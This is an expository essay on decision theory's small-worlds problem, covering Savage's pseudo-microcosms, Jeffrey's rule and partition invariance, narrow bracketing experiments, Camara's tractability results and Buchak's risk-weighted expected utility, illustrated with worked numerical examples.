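The numbers Q(B) have all the properties of probabilities. None is negative, because P3 ensures that the prize is worth having, on average, within every event that Jones does not regard as virtually impossible. The values for non-overlapping events add up, and the value for all states together is 1. Q also ranks events exactly as Jones's bets do, and no other set of probabilities does so in a pseudo-microcosm, by the uniqueness part of Savage's theorem. In the example, E[d;boom] is 1.5 and E[d] is 2, so Q(boom) is 0.75.

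In Savage's own illustration, the grand-world states are the points of a unit square, and the probability of a region is its area. The small world records only a point's distance from the left edge, so each of its states is a vertical line. The prizes are multiples of a single prize whose worth varies from point to point. Suppose, for example, that this prize is worth 1/2 + x at distance x from the left edge. The left half of the square has an area of 0.5, but the prize is worth less there, so the Q inferred from bets is only 0.375.

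By contrast, the utilities always agree. In any pseudo-microcosm, each prize's expected utility in the grand world also serves as its utility in the small world, a result that Savage called "somewhat surprising". Jones will therefore choose correctly among his tickets if he combines these utilities with Q. Suppose the lottery also offers a used sedan worth half as much as the new one in each state, and so 1 on average. Jones must choose between the used car for certain and a ticket that wins the new one in a boom. Using Q, he values the ticket at 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, which is its true value of 0.5 × 3. If he used his real probability with the average utility, he would value it at 0.5 × 2 = 1 and wrongly think the options equally good.

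The two errors cancel within the small world, but not when Jones uses a probability from it elsewhere or brings one in from outside. Suppose another lottery offers a prize worth 1 in either a boom or a slump. If he uses the 0.75 from his bets on cars, he will value a boom ticket at 0.75 instead of 0.5. Bringing in a probability is just as dangerous, as the used sedan shows, because a sound economic forecast of 0.5 gives the wrong answer when he multiplies it by the sedan's average utility. A person can follow the postulates faithfully in a pseudo-microcosm and still mistake something else for their real probabilities.

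Jones could discover the problem by adding that steady prize to the car lottery. He would be indifferent between winning it in a boom and winning it in a slump, but he would rather win the sedan in a boom. This violates P4, which requires that his choice of event not depend on the prize. He would find no violation if he considered only new and used sedans, because their values rise and fall in the same proportion. P4 holds automatically when the only outcomes are one prize and no prize.

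### When the probabilities agree

E[d;B] is the probability of B multiplied by the average of d within B, written E[d|B]. So Q(B) = P(B) × E[d|B] / E[d]. P and Q agree on every event exactly when d, the prize's extra worth, has the same average within every event that is not virtually impossible. For Jones, the average is 3 in a boom, 1 in a slump and 2 overall, so P and Q differ. In a pseudo-microcosm, the condition need only hold for one pair of prizes that differ in expected utility.

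Savage found this condition unsatisfactory because he saw no way to check it without taking the grand world "much too seriously". Two constant acts, one better than the other, would meet the condition. But a conversation with Francesco Brambilla forced Savage to admit that the idea of a consequence worth the same whatever else is true belongs to the grand world.

Savage could describe cases in which people can safely assume the condition. In a lottery with numbered tickets, the number drawn affects an ordinary person's life only through the lottery's rules, so a car is worth as much to the winner whichever number comes up. The draw is statistically independent of what the prizes turn out to be worth. Savage wanted to define this independence through simple preferences, but he did not know how. He thought people were unlikely to mistake a mere pseudo-microcosm for a real microcosm, though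 he called the lack of a usable test "ground for caution".

His confidence is reasonable for drums of tickets, which people design to be irrelevant to everything else, but much less reasonable for illness, recession or fire, which matter because they change what other things are worth. Suppose a homeowner gives a fire a probability of 0.01 and would value an extra dollar five times as much after a fire as without one. Then Q(fire) is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.99), or about 0.048. The homeowner would pay four cents for each dollar of cover while believing that the chance of a fire is only 1%.

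### Aumann's letter

In January 1971 the economist Robert Aumann described a similar case in a letter to Savage. A man loves his wife, who needs a dangerous operation and has an even chance of surviving it. He can bet a hundred dollars on her survival or on a coin landing heads. He may well bet on her survival, because money would mean little to him if she died. Savage's method would then imply that he thinks her survival is more likely than heads. Economists call utility state-dependent when, as here, the value of a consequence varies with the state.

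Savage replied that he preferred to keep consequences separate from states, even if that meant considering strange combinations, such as being hanged without damage to one's health. The same separation led him to constant acts. It keeps the theory consistent, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to learn the husband's probabilities from bets he could actually make.

No set of bets for hundred-dollar prizes can reveal them. Compare two husbands:

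| | Probability that she lives | Worth of the prize if she lives | Worth of the prize if she dies | Value of a bet on her survival | Value of a bet on her death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husband for whom the prize's worth varies | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Husband for whom it stays the same | 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Every bet has the same value for both men, because that value depends only on probability multiplied by worth. If we double the probability of a state relative to the others and halve the worth of everything in it, no choice changes.

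An observer therefore needs other evidence, such as the surgeon's record and what the husband knows about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes an approach that treats probabilities as rational degrees of belief. When a person's preferences do not reveal these degrees of belief, one can sometimes infer them from their causes, including the person's information about objective chances.

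The difficulty is less severe for a person making their own decision. Jones can take 0.5 from a forecast he trusts, provided he also stops giving the sedan the same utility in every state. He has to ask separately what winning it would be worth in a boom and in a slump.

### Jeffrey's rule

Jeffrey built this into the calculation of expected utility in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). He dropped Savage's distinction between acts, states and consequences and treated them all as propositions, each with a probability and a value. The value of a proposition is how welcome it would be to learn that it is true. For an act A and a partition of the possibilities into cells S, the rule is:

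V(A) = Σ P(S|A) V(A&S)

Here P(S|A) is the probability of S given that the person performs A, and V(A&S) is the value of performing A when S is true. The value of A is the sum of the products of these two numbers over all cells. The boom ticket is therefore worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. This calculation uses the right probability and doesn't require Savage's condition.

Jeffrey's rule does not need the condition because it assigns values to the cells of the table. Savage's small world gives a prize the same utility wherever it appears, which is its average utility over the whole grand world. Jeffrey's rule instead uses the prize's average utility within each cell. Assigning these values takes more work. For a table with four prizes and a hundred states, Savage's scheme requires four utilities, while Jeffrey's may require four hundred, one for each prize in each state.

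The rule gives the same value to an act whichever partition one uses, a property known as partition invariance. To see why, suppose there are finitely many complete descriptions of the world, w, each of which settles everything the person cares about. The value of any proposition is the average value of the descriptions in which it is true, weighted by their probabilities given that proposition. So the value of an act is:

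V(A) = Σ P(w|A) V(w)

Jeffrey's rule gives the same V(A) for every partition. Within a cell S, V(A&S) is the sum of P(w|A&S) V(w) over the descriptions w in S, and the rule multiplies this sum by P(S|A). For each w in S, P(S|A) × P(w|A&S) equals P(w|A), because the chance of w is the chance of reaching its cell multiplied by the chance of w within that cell. Each description belongs to exactly one cell, so adding up the cells gives the sum of P(w|A) V(w) over all descriptions, which is V(A).

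### The omelette with a guest

The omelette table gives a value of 0 to breaking a rotten egg into the bowl, which leaves no omelette. Suppose the man remembers that a guest will come to breakfast with probability 0.6. If the guest comes, having no omelette is worth −5, because the man would be embarrassed as well as hungry; otherwise it is still worth 0. Assume for now that the egg's condition, the man's choice and the guest's plans are independent, and that the guest changes no other entry.

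He can keep the two original columns and correct only the value of having no omelette, which becomes 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 0 = −3. Breaking the egg into the bowl is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−3) = 8.7 instead of 9.0. The saucer is still worth 8.8, so he should use the saucer.

He could instead have given the guest a column, or even left the egg out of the table:

| Columns of the table | Calculation for the bowl | Value |
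|---|---|---|
| Egg good; egg rotten | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−3) | 8.7 |
| Guest; no guest | 0.6 × 8.5 + 0.4 × 9 | 8.7 |
| Good, guest; good, no guest; rotten, guest; rotten, no guest | 0.54 × 10 + 0.36 × 10 + 0.06 × (−5) + 0.04 × 0 | 8.7 |

In the middle row, using the bowl is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5 when a guest comes and 9 when nobody comes.

Savage would have dealt with this doubt by splitting the states. With Jeffrey's rule the table can stay the same size, as long as the man puts the right average in each cell.

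The average for each cell must use the probabilities conditional on that cell. Suppose the household shops for fresh eggs when it expects company, so a rotten egg is a sign that nobody is coming. The overall probability of a guest is still 0.6, but the probability given a rotten egg is only 0.2. Breaking a rotten egg into the bowl is then worth 0.2 × (−5) = −1, and using the bowl is worth 8.9 overall, which again beats using the saucer. If the man had used the overall average of −3, he would have made the wrong choice.

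Going back to bed would also leave him with no omelette. If the egg is good, the probability of a guest is about 0.64, and having no omelette is worth about −3.2, compared with −1 in another cell. Savage's condition fails here, and a table with one utility for each consequence cannot represent the difference.

### Joyce's answer to the small-worlds problem

James Joyce has made the fullest case that partition invariance solves Savage's problem. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, points out that Savage's formula is certain to give correct expected utilities only in grand-world decisions, whose outcomes settle everything the agent cares about. People never face decisions described so finely, so he argues that a theory that applies to their actual choices must give the same answer on coarse and fine partitions. Joyce (1999), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, also prefers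 Jeffrey's theory because Ethan Bolker's representation theorem for it does not need constant acts.

This answer to Laskey's first question puts a condition on small-world preferences. The man's preference for the saucer is sound if he would still prefer it after working through every detail he has left out, using the probabilities and values he would give them. Partition invariance guarantees that a coarse table meets this condition when each cell's value equals the average that the omitted details would produce.

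Jeffrey's theory has its own drawback, because preferences no longer determine unique probabilities. On a scale where learning nothing new has a value of 0, Jones might give a boom a probability of 0.5 and a value of 1, and a slump a probability of 0.5 and a value of −1. He then ranks a boom first, no news second and a slump last. Probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 with values of 1 and −3 produce the same ranking, and they also average to 0. A ranking of only three items can't determine unique probabilities, but Bolker proved that even an extremely rich ranking doesn't, unless the values are unbounded. His formulas convert one set of probabilities and values into another with the same ranking by offsetting changes in probability with changes in value, as in the case of the two husbands.

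Joyce does not regard this as a reason to go back to Savage. He argues that theories that derive unique probabilities from preferences alone assume an implausibly rich supply of prospects. For any two events, they require one prospect whose results depend on the first and another whose equally desirable results depend on the second. He also rejects the idea that people hold only the beliefs their preferences reveal, since a Buddhist who had extinguished all desire could still think some events unlikely.

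Instead, Joyce gives the agent a separate ranking of propositions by confidence, with its own axioms. He proves that if the two rankings each obey their axioms and satisfy two conditions linking them, exactly one set of probabilities fits both. These axioms again require endlessly divisible possibilities. But Joyce takes such axioms to require only that an agent's opinions could be extended to a full ranking, so nobody has to hold all the opinions in it. This suits bounded agents, although their rough judgements still don't determine exact probabilities.

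### When an act is only a sign

Jeffrey's rule uses P(S|A), the probability of a state given an act, so it is sensitive to anything the act indicates. Often it should be, as when studying makes passing an exam more likely. A student who ignored this would conclude that, whether they are going to pass or fail, studying is wasted effort. But an act can also be evidence for a state that it does not help bring about.

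Suppose the omelette-maker has noticed that he tends to reach for the saucer on mornings when the egg turns out to be rotten, perhaps because he unconsciously detects a faint smell. The probability that the egg is rotten is 0.3 given that he uses the saucer and 0.05 given that he uses the bowl. If the guest is as likely as before, whatever the state of the egg, Jeffrey's rule gives the saucer 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 7 = 8.4 and the bowl 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−3) = 9.35. But his choice doesn't affect whether the egg is rotten, and if he uses the overall probability of 0.1 for both acts, the saucer is better, by 8.8 to 8.7.

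Causal decision theorists hold that the man should count only what his act would bring about. David Lewis's version weights each state by its probability without conditioning on the act, as in the last calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Lewis's observation that this formula is not partition invariant. Suppose the man labels his columns by how well breakfast turns out, with one column for results worth 10, another for results worth 9, and so on. Every act is then worth 9 in the second column, and likewise for the others. Since the columns' probabilities are also the same for every act, the formula gives all acts the same value.

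Lewis avoided such results by requiring every column to be a dependency hypothesis, a maximally specific account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what the agent does. This restores much of the grand world's detail to the table. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, explains that Lewis also used coarser states to spell out these hypotheses, but required the states to be "rich", meaning that once the agent knows the act and the state, learning the true dependency hypothesis adds nothing more that matters. A bounded agent would have as much trouble verifying richness as Savage had with his own condition.

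Joyce restores partition invariance by keeping Jeffrey's formula and changing the probabilities in it. He replaces probabilities given the act with probabilities on the supposition that the agent were to perform it, which change only to reflect what the act would cause. If the omelette-maker supposes that he were to use the saucer, the probability that the egg is rotten stays the same. The earlier proof still works because it uses only the rule for multiplying probabilities, which suppositional probabilities also obey. The three ways of dividing up the guest and the egg again give 8.7 for the bowl.

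Joyce therefore accepts Jeffrey's account of how the values of coarse and fine descriptions must be related, but rejects his original account of which act to choose. Others have tried to rescue Lewis's version. *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) proposes a variant that draws on causal modelling and argues that it can apply to small-world decisions. The dispute has limited bearing on the small-worlds problem because Jeffrey's averaging can be used with either kind of probability.

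### Where the cell values come from

Partition invariance relates numbers that an agent already has. In the original omelette table, the man wrote 0 for having no omelette because he had not thought about a guest. Jeffrey's rule then gives 9.0 for the bowl, as Savage's does. To replace 0 with −3, he had to think of the guest, estimate a probability and imagine the embarrassment, and Jeffrey's rule includes none of these steps.

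The limitation is clearest when a partition has only one cell, which covers every possibility. The table then has one column, with correct entries of 8.7 for the bowl and 8.8 for the saucer. But the man could fill in this table only if he had already solved his problem. Every coarse table leaves out some of the work needed to fill it in, and coarser tables leave out more.

Doing that work in full would defeat the purpose of a small model, because one cell can stand for a vast number of combinations of omitted details. Joyce's answer shows that a correct coarse table exists for any coherent agent, but a bounded agent may therefore be unable to compute its entries.

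Bounded agents can estimate these averages with less work. Someone who has ruined many breakfasts may remember roughly how bad they were on average, and that average already reflects the guests, the late trains and everything else that went wrong, even things they never listed. The estimate is good only if current circumstances resemble the past ones. If they lived alone when they ruined all those breakfasts, for example, their average leaves out guests.

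Often a rough value is enough. The bowl beats the saucer if 0.9 × 10 plus a tenth of the cell's value is more than 8.8, so the cell must be worth more than −2. If having no omelette is worth −5 with a guest and 0 without one, and the guest's plans are independent of the egg, the bowl is better when the probability of a guest is below 0.4. The man therefore need not decide whether that probability is 0.6 or 0.7. By the report's standard of adequacy, his original two-column table was adequate only on mornings when a guest was unlikely.

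He can also use partition invariance as a check by evaluating the same act with two different tables. If he values the bowl at 9.0 when he thinks about the egg and at 8.7 when he thinks about the guest, at least one of his entries must be wrong. The check takes little effort, but it does not identify which entry to change. Even if the tables agree, both may be wrong because they leave out the same thing.

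Joyce's condition is harder to apply when the man has never considered a guest. It compares his coarse table with the values he would give to the missing details, and he may have no settled view of those details. Laskey allowed for this by not assuming that an agent has beliefs about the grand world. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, goes further and treats probabilities, preferences and small worlds as things that people construct.

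## Leaving out other decisions and other risks

A small world can leave out other decisions and their risks, as well as parts of the decision at hand, such as the breakfast guest the man forgot. Someone offered a bet rarely includes their pension, their house and next year's holiday in the same decision table, although the money they win or lose could affect all three. Savage held that, strictly speaking, such choices are all parts of one decision about how to live. A bounded agent has to make them separately, and needs to know when the best choice in a small world is also part of the best overall plan.

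### When a decision can stand alone

Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, give conditions that guarantee that a small world is good enough. They compare a person who is aware of only some of the events that matter and some of the choices open to her with a fully aware version of herself, who has probabilities and utilities for everything. Her small world is good enough if the option with the highest expected utility in it is part of a plan that her fully aware self would consider best.

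Two conditions are jointly sufficient. One is that the events she considers are statistically independent of those she leaves out. The other concerns utility. Let u_r be the utility of the results in her small world, and u_u the utility of the results she leaves out. Neither set of results may depend on the events or choices that produce the other, and her overall utility must have the form

u = u_r + u_u + k·u_r·u_u

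Here k is a constant, and 1 + k·u_r and 1 + k·u_u must always be positive. If k is positive, doing well in one part of life makes doing well in the other worth more. If k is negative, it makes doing well in the other worth less, and if k is zero, it makes no difference.

The proof is shortest when k is zero. Overall expected utility is then the expected value of u_r plus the expected value of u_u. Her choice in the small world affects only the first term, so she should maximize it. This case does not require independence, because expected values add even when the quantities are correlated.

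When k is not zero, multiplying both sides of the formula by k and adding 1 gives a product:

1 + k·u = (1 + k·u_r)(1 + k·u_u)

The proof now needs independence so that the average of the product equals the product of the two factors' averages. Both factors are positive. If k is positive, she maximises u by making each factor's average as large as possible, and she can do this separately for each. If k is negative, a larger u means a smaller product, so she should make each average as small as possible, and the average of 1 + k·u_r is smallest when the average of u_r is largest. In both cases, the best choice in the small world is part of the best overall plan.

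Grant and Quiggin's example is a person with constant absolute risk aversion, whose willingness to take a gamble does not depend on their wealth. Their utility from an amount of money c is 1 − e^(−αc), where a larger α means more risk aversion. If their money is the sum of what the two parts of life bring in, this utility fits the formula with k = −1.

Suppose a person with α = 1/100 can bet on a fair coin, winning 60 or losing 40. Maximising utility means minimising the average of e^(−c/100), which is 1.02 with the bet and 1 without it, so the person should refuse. Savings of 200 would multiply both numbers by e^(−2), or about 0.135. An independent gamble would also multiply both by a single factor. Refusing is still better, so the person can ignore the savings and the other gamble.

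Grant and Quiggin extend the result to someone who notices more possibilities as time passes. Her decisions are sequentially consistent if, after becoming aware of more, she would still consider them the best given the information she had when she made them. Suppose she refuses the bet in January and discovers in June that her employer offers a pension scheme, which gives her a new decision to make. If the new events are independent of the old ones, and their results combine with the earlier results by a formula of the same form, the discovery gives her no reason to think she should have accepted the bet. The same proof applies each time she notices something new.

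Under these conditions, an adviser who tells her about further possibilities only gives her more to compute when she makes the original decision. If the conditions don't hold, the advice may improve her choice. Grant and Quiggin describe their conditions as "quite stringent", and some ordinary attitudes to money violate them.

### Savings outside the model

Suppose a man's utility is the logarithm of his total wealth, so that doubling his wealth is always worth the same to him. He is offered the same bet, to win 60 or lose 40 on a fair coin. He values a gamble between two equally likely levels of wealth the same as having the square root of their product for certain.

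| Wealth before the bet | Wealth after winning or losing | Equivalent certain wealth | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 160 or 60 | 98.0 | Refuse |
| 300 | 360 or 260 | 305.9 | Accept |

If he has 100 in his current account and 200 in savings, he should accept, but he will refuse if his model includes only the current account.

He does not need to know his savings exactly. If w is his total wealth, accepting is better when (w + 60)(w − 40) is greater than w², which means when w is above 120. A model that includes only the 100 in his current account is therefore adequate if he has less than 20 elsewhere. Grant and Quiggin's conditions are sufficient for a small world to give the right answer, but not necessary.

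Leaving out a risk can matter even if the risk is independent of the bet and its average payoff is zero. If the man has 140, he should accept the bet, because accepting is equivalent to having 141.4 for certain. Now suppose that he will also win or lose 80 on the toss of another fair coin. If he refuses the bet, he will end up with 220 or 60, which is equivalent to 114.9 for certain. If he accepts, he will end up with 280, 180, 120 or 20, which is equivalent to only 104.9. He should now refuse, because losing both gambles would leave him with only 20. If he replaced the coin toss with its average payoff of zero, he would accept.

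The trouble comes from combining logarithmic utility with fixed sums of money. If he instead invests everything he has this year and again next year, his final wealth is his starting wealth multiplied by each year's growth. Here k is zero, and the logarithm of his final wealth is a sum with a separate term for each year. He can therefore choose this year's investment without considering next year's, even if the returns are correlated.

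### Insurance and correlated risks

An insurance example shows what can go wrong when the utility condition holds but independence fails. A homeowner has constant absolute risk aversion, again with α = 1/100. She faces a 10% chance of a flood that would cost her 100, and a policy covering the whole loss costs 12.

If she lists only the premium and the payment, the policy looks like a poor gamble. She has a 90% chance of losing 12 and a 10% chance of gaining 88, an average loss of 2. Given her caution, the policy seems as bad as a certain loss of about 5.5. Including the house changes the comparison, because the payment comes exactly when she needs it. Being uninsured is as bad as a certain loss of about 15.9, while being insured costs her exactly 12, so she should buy the policy.

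If she were risk-neutral (k = 0), she would care only about the average amount of money, so the correlation would make no difference. She would refuse the policy whether or not she included the house, because it costs 12 and pays out 10 on average.

The cautious homeowner should refuse a lottery ticket that costs 12 and has a 10% chance, unrelated to floods, of paying 100. An observer who records only the sums and their probabilities will see her buy one gamble and refuse another that looks identical. Her preferences will seem to violate expected utility theory, although she is maximising expected utility in the larger world. Grant and Quiggin relate such cases to a 1992 argument by Robert Bordley and Gordon Hazen that preferences within a small world may not fit expected utility when similar conditions fail.

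### Deciding one thing at a time

People often make decisions separately even when all the relevant information is in front of them. Economists call this habit narrow bracketing. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, tested it with two choices on one sheet of paper. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, later used this version:

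- In one decision, participants choose between A, a certain gain of £2.40, and B, a 25% chance of gaining £10.
- In the other, they choose between C, a certain loss of £7.50, and D, a 75% chance of losing £10.

Both choices count, and the amounts are added together. Many people prefer a certain gain to a gamble but will gamble to avoid a certain loss, so they choose A and D. Adding up the amounts shows that this is a mistake:

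| Combination | Result with 25% probability | Result with 75% probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | Gain £2.40 | Lose £7.60 |
| B and C | Gain £2.50 | Lose £7.50 |

Together, B and C offer the same chances as A and D, plus ten pence. Nobody who prefers more money to less has a reason to choose A and D, and economists say that B and C dominate A and D. Yet 60% of Tversky and Kahneman's participants chose A and D for small real stakes, and 73% did so for large hypothetical ones.

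Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the experiment at University College London with 190 people, mostly students, in four groups. They told everyone that the gambles were independent. Two groups won or lost real money on top of a £22 fee for taking part, while the other two made hypothetical choices.

| Group | Participants | Share choosing A and D |
|---|---|---|
| Real money, two separate decisions | 53 | 28% |
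| Hypothetical, two separate decisions | 44 | 34% |
| Hypothetical, amounts 100 times larger | 48 | 54% |
| Real money, one choice among the four combinations | 45 | 0% |

Using real money made no statistically significant difference, but adding up the amounts for the participants eliminated the mistake. A survey of a representative sample of Americans, using hypothetical dollars, found a similar contrast. Of the 88 people who saw a version of the problem as two decisions, 66% chose the dominated combination, compared with 6% of the 86 who saw the combinations. In another problem, 29% of those who saw the combinations still chose the dominated one. Rabin and Weizsäcker could not explain this result.

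The 28% figure probably understates how many of the paid participants decided narrowly. Another 40% chose both gambles and 21% chose both certain amounts, and neither pattern shows whether a person considered the decisions together. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated that people made about 89% of the decisions narrowly, using a statistical model that assumed everyone had the same preferences. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) classified people individually in several experiments and found that 68–78% decided narrowly and 6–13% broadly.

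Rabin and Weizsäcker also proved that such mistakes are possible for almost any attitude to risk. If someone brackets narrowly and does not have constant absolute risk aversion, there is always a pair of simple, independent decisions in which they will choose a dominated combination. The man with logarithmic utility and a wealth of 100 is an example. Suppose he faces these two decisions:

- He can lose 2 for certain, or take a fair-coin bet that wins 60 or loses 40. The bet is equivalent to a loss of slightly more than 2, so he takes the certain loss.
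- He can gain 205 for certain, or take a fair-coin bet that wins 260 or 160. The bet is equivalent to a gain of about 205.9, so he takes the bet.

Together, these choices give him equal chances of gaining 258 and 158. The opposite choices would have given him equal chances of gaining 265 and 165, 7 more in each case. He gave up 12 on average to avoid a risk in the first decision, then took the same risk in the second for an average gain of only 5, because he became less cautious when the amounts were higher. A person with constant absolute risk aversion would never do this, and Grant and Quiggin's result implies the same for independent gambles.

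### Bracketing and computation

The London students had only four combinations to compare. But with 50 decisions and two options in each, there are 2^50 combinations, more than a quadrillion. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, asks which expected-utility maximisers would make tractable choices, meaning choices that an algorithm can make quickly, in the sense used to define NP-hard problems. The person can choose freely in each decision, with no shared budget, and the results of different decisions may be correlated.

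Camara's simplest theorem applies to people who don't care which decision a result comes from, such as an investor who values a dollar equally whichever asset produces it. If P ≠ NP, meaning that no quick method exists for NP-hard problems, such a person can maximise expected utility tractably only if their utility is a sum of separate utilities, one for each decision. Narrow bracketing then doesn't lower their expected utility. An investor who cares only about total income must therefore be risk-neutral, so k must be zero in Grant and Quiggin's formula. Constant absolute risk aversion is not enough, because the investor may face correlated gambles.

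The proof turns a logical puzzle into an expected-utility problem. In one of Camara's examples, a person can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils, so several pieces are worth no more than one. For each kind of fruit, the person chooses between two tickets that deliver it in different states. They should choose tickets that together deliver fruit in as many states as possible, so they cannot evaluate any ticket alone.

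One NP-hard puzzle starts with a list of conditions, such as "P is true or Q is false", that each mention two statements. The solver must choose which statements to make true so that as many conditions as possible hold. Camara assigns each condition a separate set of states with an equal share of the probability, and represents each statement by a choice between a "true" ticket and a "false" ticket. A ticket delivers fruit in the states assigned to the conditions it satisfies. The probability of getting fruit is then the proportion of conditions that hold, so anyone who could always choose the best tickets quickly could also solve the puzzle quickly. Camara constructs similar reductions for every other utility that treats the decisions alike but is not a sum.

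If the decisions are not interchangeable, a limited agent can still take some connections between them into account. Suppose someone must choose one of ten cities and decide whether to buy each of twenty products, such as sunscreen and a winter coat. The value of each product depends on the city but not on the other products. They can work out the best purchases for each city, one product at a time, and then choose the city. This takes 10 × 20 × 2 = 400 evaluations, far fewer than the more than ten million complete plans.

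Camara calls this approach dynamic choice bracketing and proves, under a stronger assumption about computational difficulty, that all tractable expected-utility choices are equivalent to some version of it. A network that links every two decisions that affect each other's value must remain sparse as the number of decisions grows.

Many goals do not have this structure. An agent with one of these goals could still obey the axioms of expected utility by maximising a simpler utility function, but Camara shows that it may do much better by violating them.

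Suppose the agent wants to maximise the expected square root of its total income. It faces 98 decisions, and there are 100 equally likely states. In each decision, it can take a "common" ticket, which pays 1 in states 99 and 100, or an "own" ticket, which pays 1 in a single state that no other ticket covers. A common ticket is twice as likely to pay, so an agent that brackets narrowly takes all 98 of them. It then has a 2% chance of receiving 98 and otherwise receives nothing. The expected square root of its income is 0.02 × √98, or about 0.20.

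A greedy algorithm makes the decisions in order, taking its earlier choices into account and assuming that later decisions will pay nothing. It first takes a common ticket. A second common ticket would raise the square root from 1 to about 1.41 in two states, which adds 0.0083 to the expected square root. An own ticket adds 0.01, so the algorithm takes own tickets in the remaining 97 decisions. The expected square root is then 0.02 + 0.97 = 0.99, almost five times as high.

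For any goal in which extra gains never hurt and have diminishing value, the greedy algorithm achieves at least half the best possible result. Camara proves that for many such goals, including the square root of total income, no tractable method that obeys the axioms can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result as the number of decisions grows. The proof also relies on an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. The greedy algorithm violates the axiom of continuity because it gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones. An agent can also run both the greedy algorithm and a method that obeys the axioms, then keep whichever plan scores better on its real goal.

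This complicates Laskey's question about what justifies decision theory in a small model. Coherence is valuable partly because incoherent choices can waste money, as choosing the dominated gambles does, but a limited agent that insists on coherence across all its possible decisions may waste more money.

Camara's theorems concern how computing time grows over all possible sets of options. They do not imply that any particular problem is hard, since an algorithm could store the best answer to it. They also don't explain why people bracket narrowly when they have only two decisions. Perhaps people carry over a habit that saves effort in larger problems, but the theorems do not establish this.

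### Theories that put more weight on bad outcomes

Some philosophers think rational people may be more cautious than expected utility theory allows. Lara Buchak defended the best-known proposal, risk-weighted expected utility, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). To evaluate a gamble, a person starts with the utility of its worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in turn. Expected utility theory multiplies each improvement by the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak's theory first applies a risk function r to that probability. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which turns a probability of 0.5 into a weight of 0.25.

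In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) show that merging outcomes can change a gamble's value under this theory. Suppose a gamble has three equally likely outcomes, with utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Its risk-weighted value is 0 + (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9.

We can now merge the two worse outcomes into one. Together they form an even chance of 0 or 1, with a risk-weighted value of (1/2)² = 1/4. The coarser gamble has a 2/3 chance of 1/4 and a 1/3 chance of 2, so its value is now 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9, although the person's situation hasn't changed. Ordinary expected utility is partition invariant, so it stays at 1.

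The theory also makes it harder to set other decisions aside. Thoma and Weisberg note that someone with this risk function, and utility proportional to money, would refuse an even chance of winning $299 or losing $100. The bet's value is −100 + (1/2)² × 399, or −$0.25. With two such bets on independent coins, the person could lose $200, win $199 or win $598. The combined value is −200 + (3/4)² × 399 + (1/4)² × 399, or about $49. The person should therefore refuse one bet but accept two. With utility proportional to money, an expected-utility maximiser could evaluate each bet separately.

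Buchak accordingly treats the theory as one for the grand world, in which each outcome includes everything the person cares about. Thoma and Weisberg argue that this undermines one of its main attractions, its treatment of a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. The puzzle has two choices:

- A is $1 million for certain. B is an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
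- C is a 10% chance of $5 million. D is an 11% chance of $1 million.

Many people prefer A to B and C to D, which expected utility theory does not allow. If the utility of winning nothing is 0, preferring A means that 0.11 times the utility of $1 million is greater than 0.10 times the utility of $5 million, and preferring C means the opposite. Buchak's theory allows both preferences, for example with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for winning nothing, $1 million and $5 million.

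But a million dollars does not determine how someone's life will go. Thoma and Weisberg replace each prize with a bell-shaped distribution of possible lives, centred on the prize's original utility with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Option | Risk-weighted value if each prize has a fixed utility | Risk-weighted value if each prize is itself a gamble |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.887 |
| B | 0.990 | 0.900 |
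| C | 0.020 | −0.073 |
| D | 0.012 | −0.079 |

In the larger world, A loses the certainty that made it attractive and B is better, so the theory no longer supports the usual preferences. Thoma and Weisberg tried other exponents in the risk function and found none that restored both preferences at this standard deviation. A standard deviation of 0.1 works with some exponents, but they consider it implausibly small because it makes a person almost certain that life with the million will go better than that person would otherwise expect.

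Buchak (2017, *Replies to Commentators*) agrees that the theory does not work in small worlds, but disputes the model. A million dollars makes very bad lives unlikely without ruling them out, so its distribution should have a long tail on the bad side, while the distribution for winning nothing should have one on the good side. With such distributions, and a smaller difference in utility between $1 million and $5 million, the usual preferences return for a wider range of standard deviations. Buchak admits that nobody really knows how most people see these prizes.

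Buchak also argues that a thought experiment can define its own grand world. Someone considering Allais's choices can treat the prizes as final outcomes, just as people accept the stated details of other imaginary cases. The usual preferences then reveal a kind of reasoning that expected utility theory leaves out, even if nobody ever faces those choices. This is a reasonable defence of Buchak's theory as an account of ideal preferences, but it doesn't help people with real decisions, where the prizes are seldom final outcomes.

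*Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (Briggs 2020) raises a related problem about series of choices. Buchak's theory permits violations of Savage's sure-thing principle, and these can lead a person to adopt a plan even though another would turn out better in every state. Briggs also argues that followers of the theory lose a valuable way of simplifying their decisions. Buchak denies that they are irrational, but accepts that the argument identifies some of the theory's disadvantages.

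Thoma and Weisberg suggest how a bounded agent could handle those difficulties. Buchak holds that, under plausible assumptions, people who follow her theory make much the same choices in the grand world as people who maximise ordinary expected utility. Ordinary expected utility also gives the same results in a small world as in the grand world if the small world's utilities are the right averages. Someone who accepts Buchak's theory but can't work with the grand world would therefore usually come closer to its grand-world recommendations by maximising ordinary expected utility in a small world than by applying Buchak's theory there.

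## Justifying a small model without a grand one behind it

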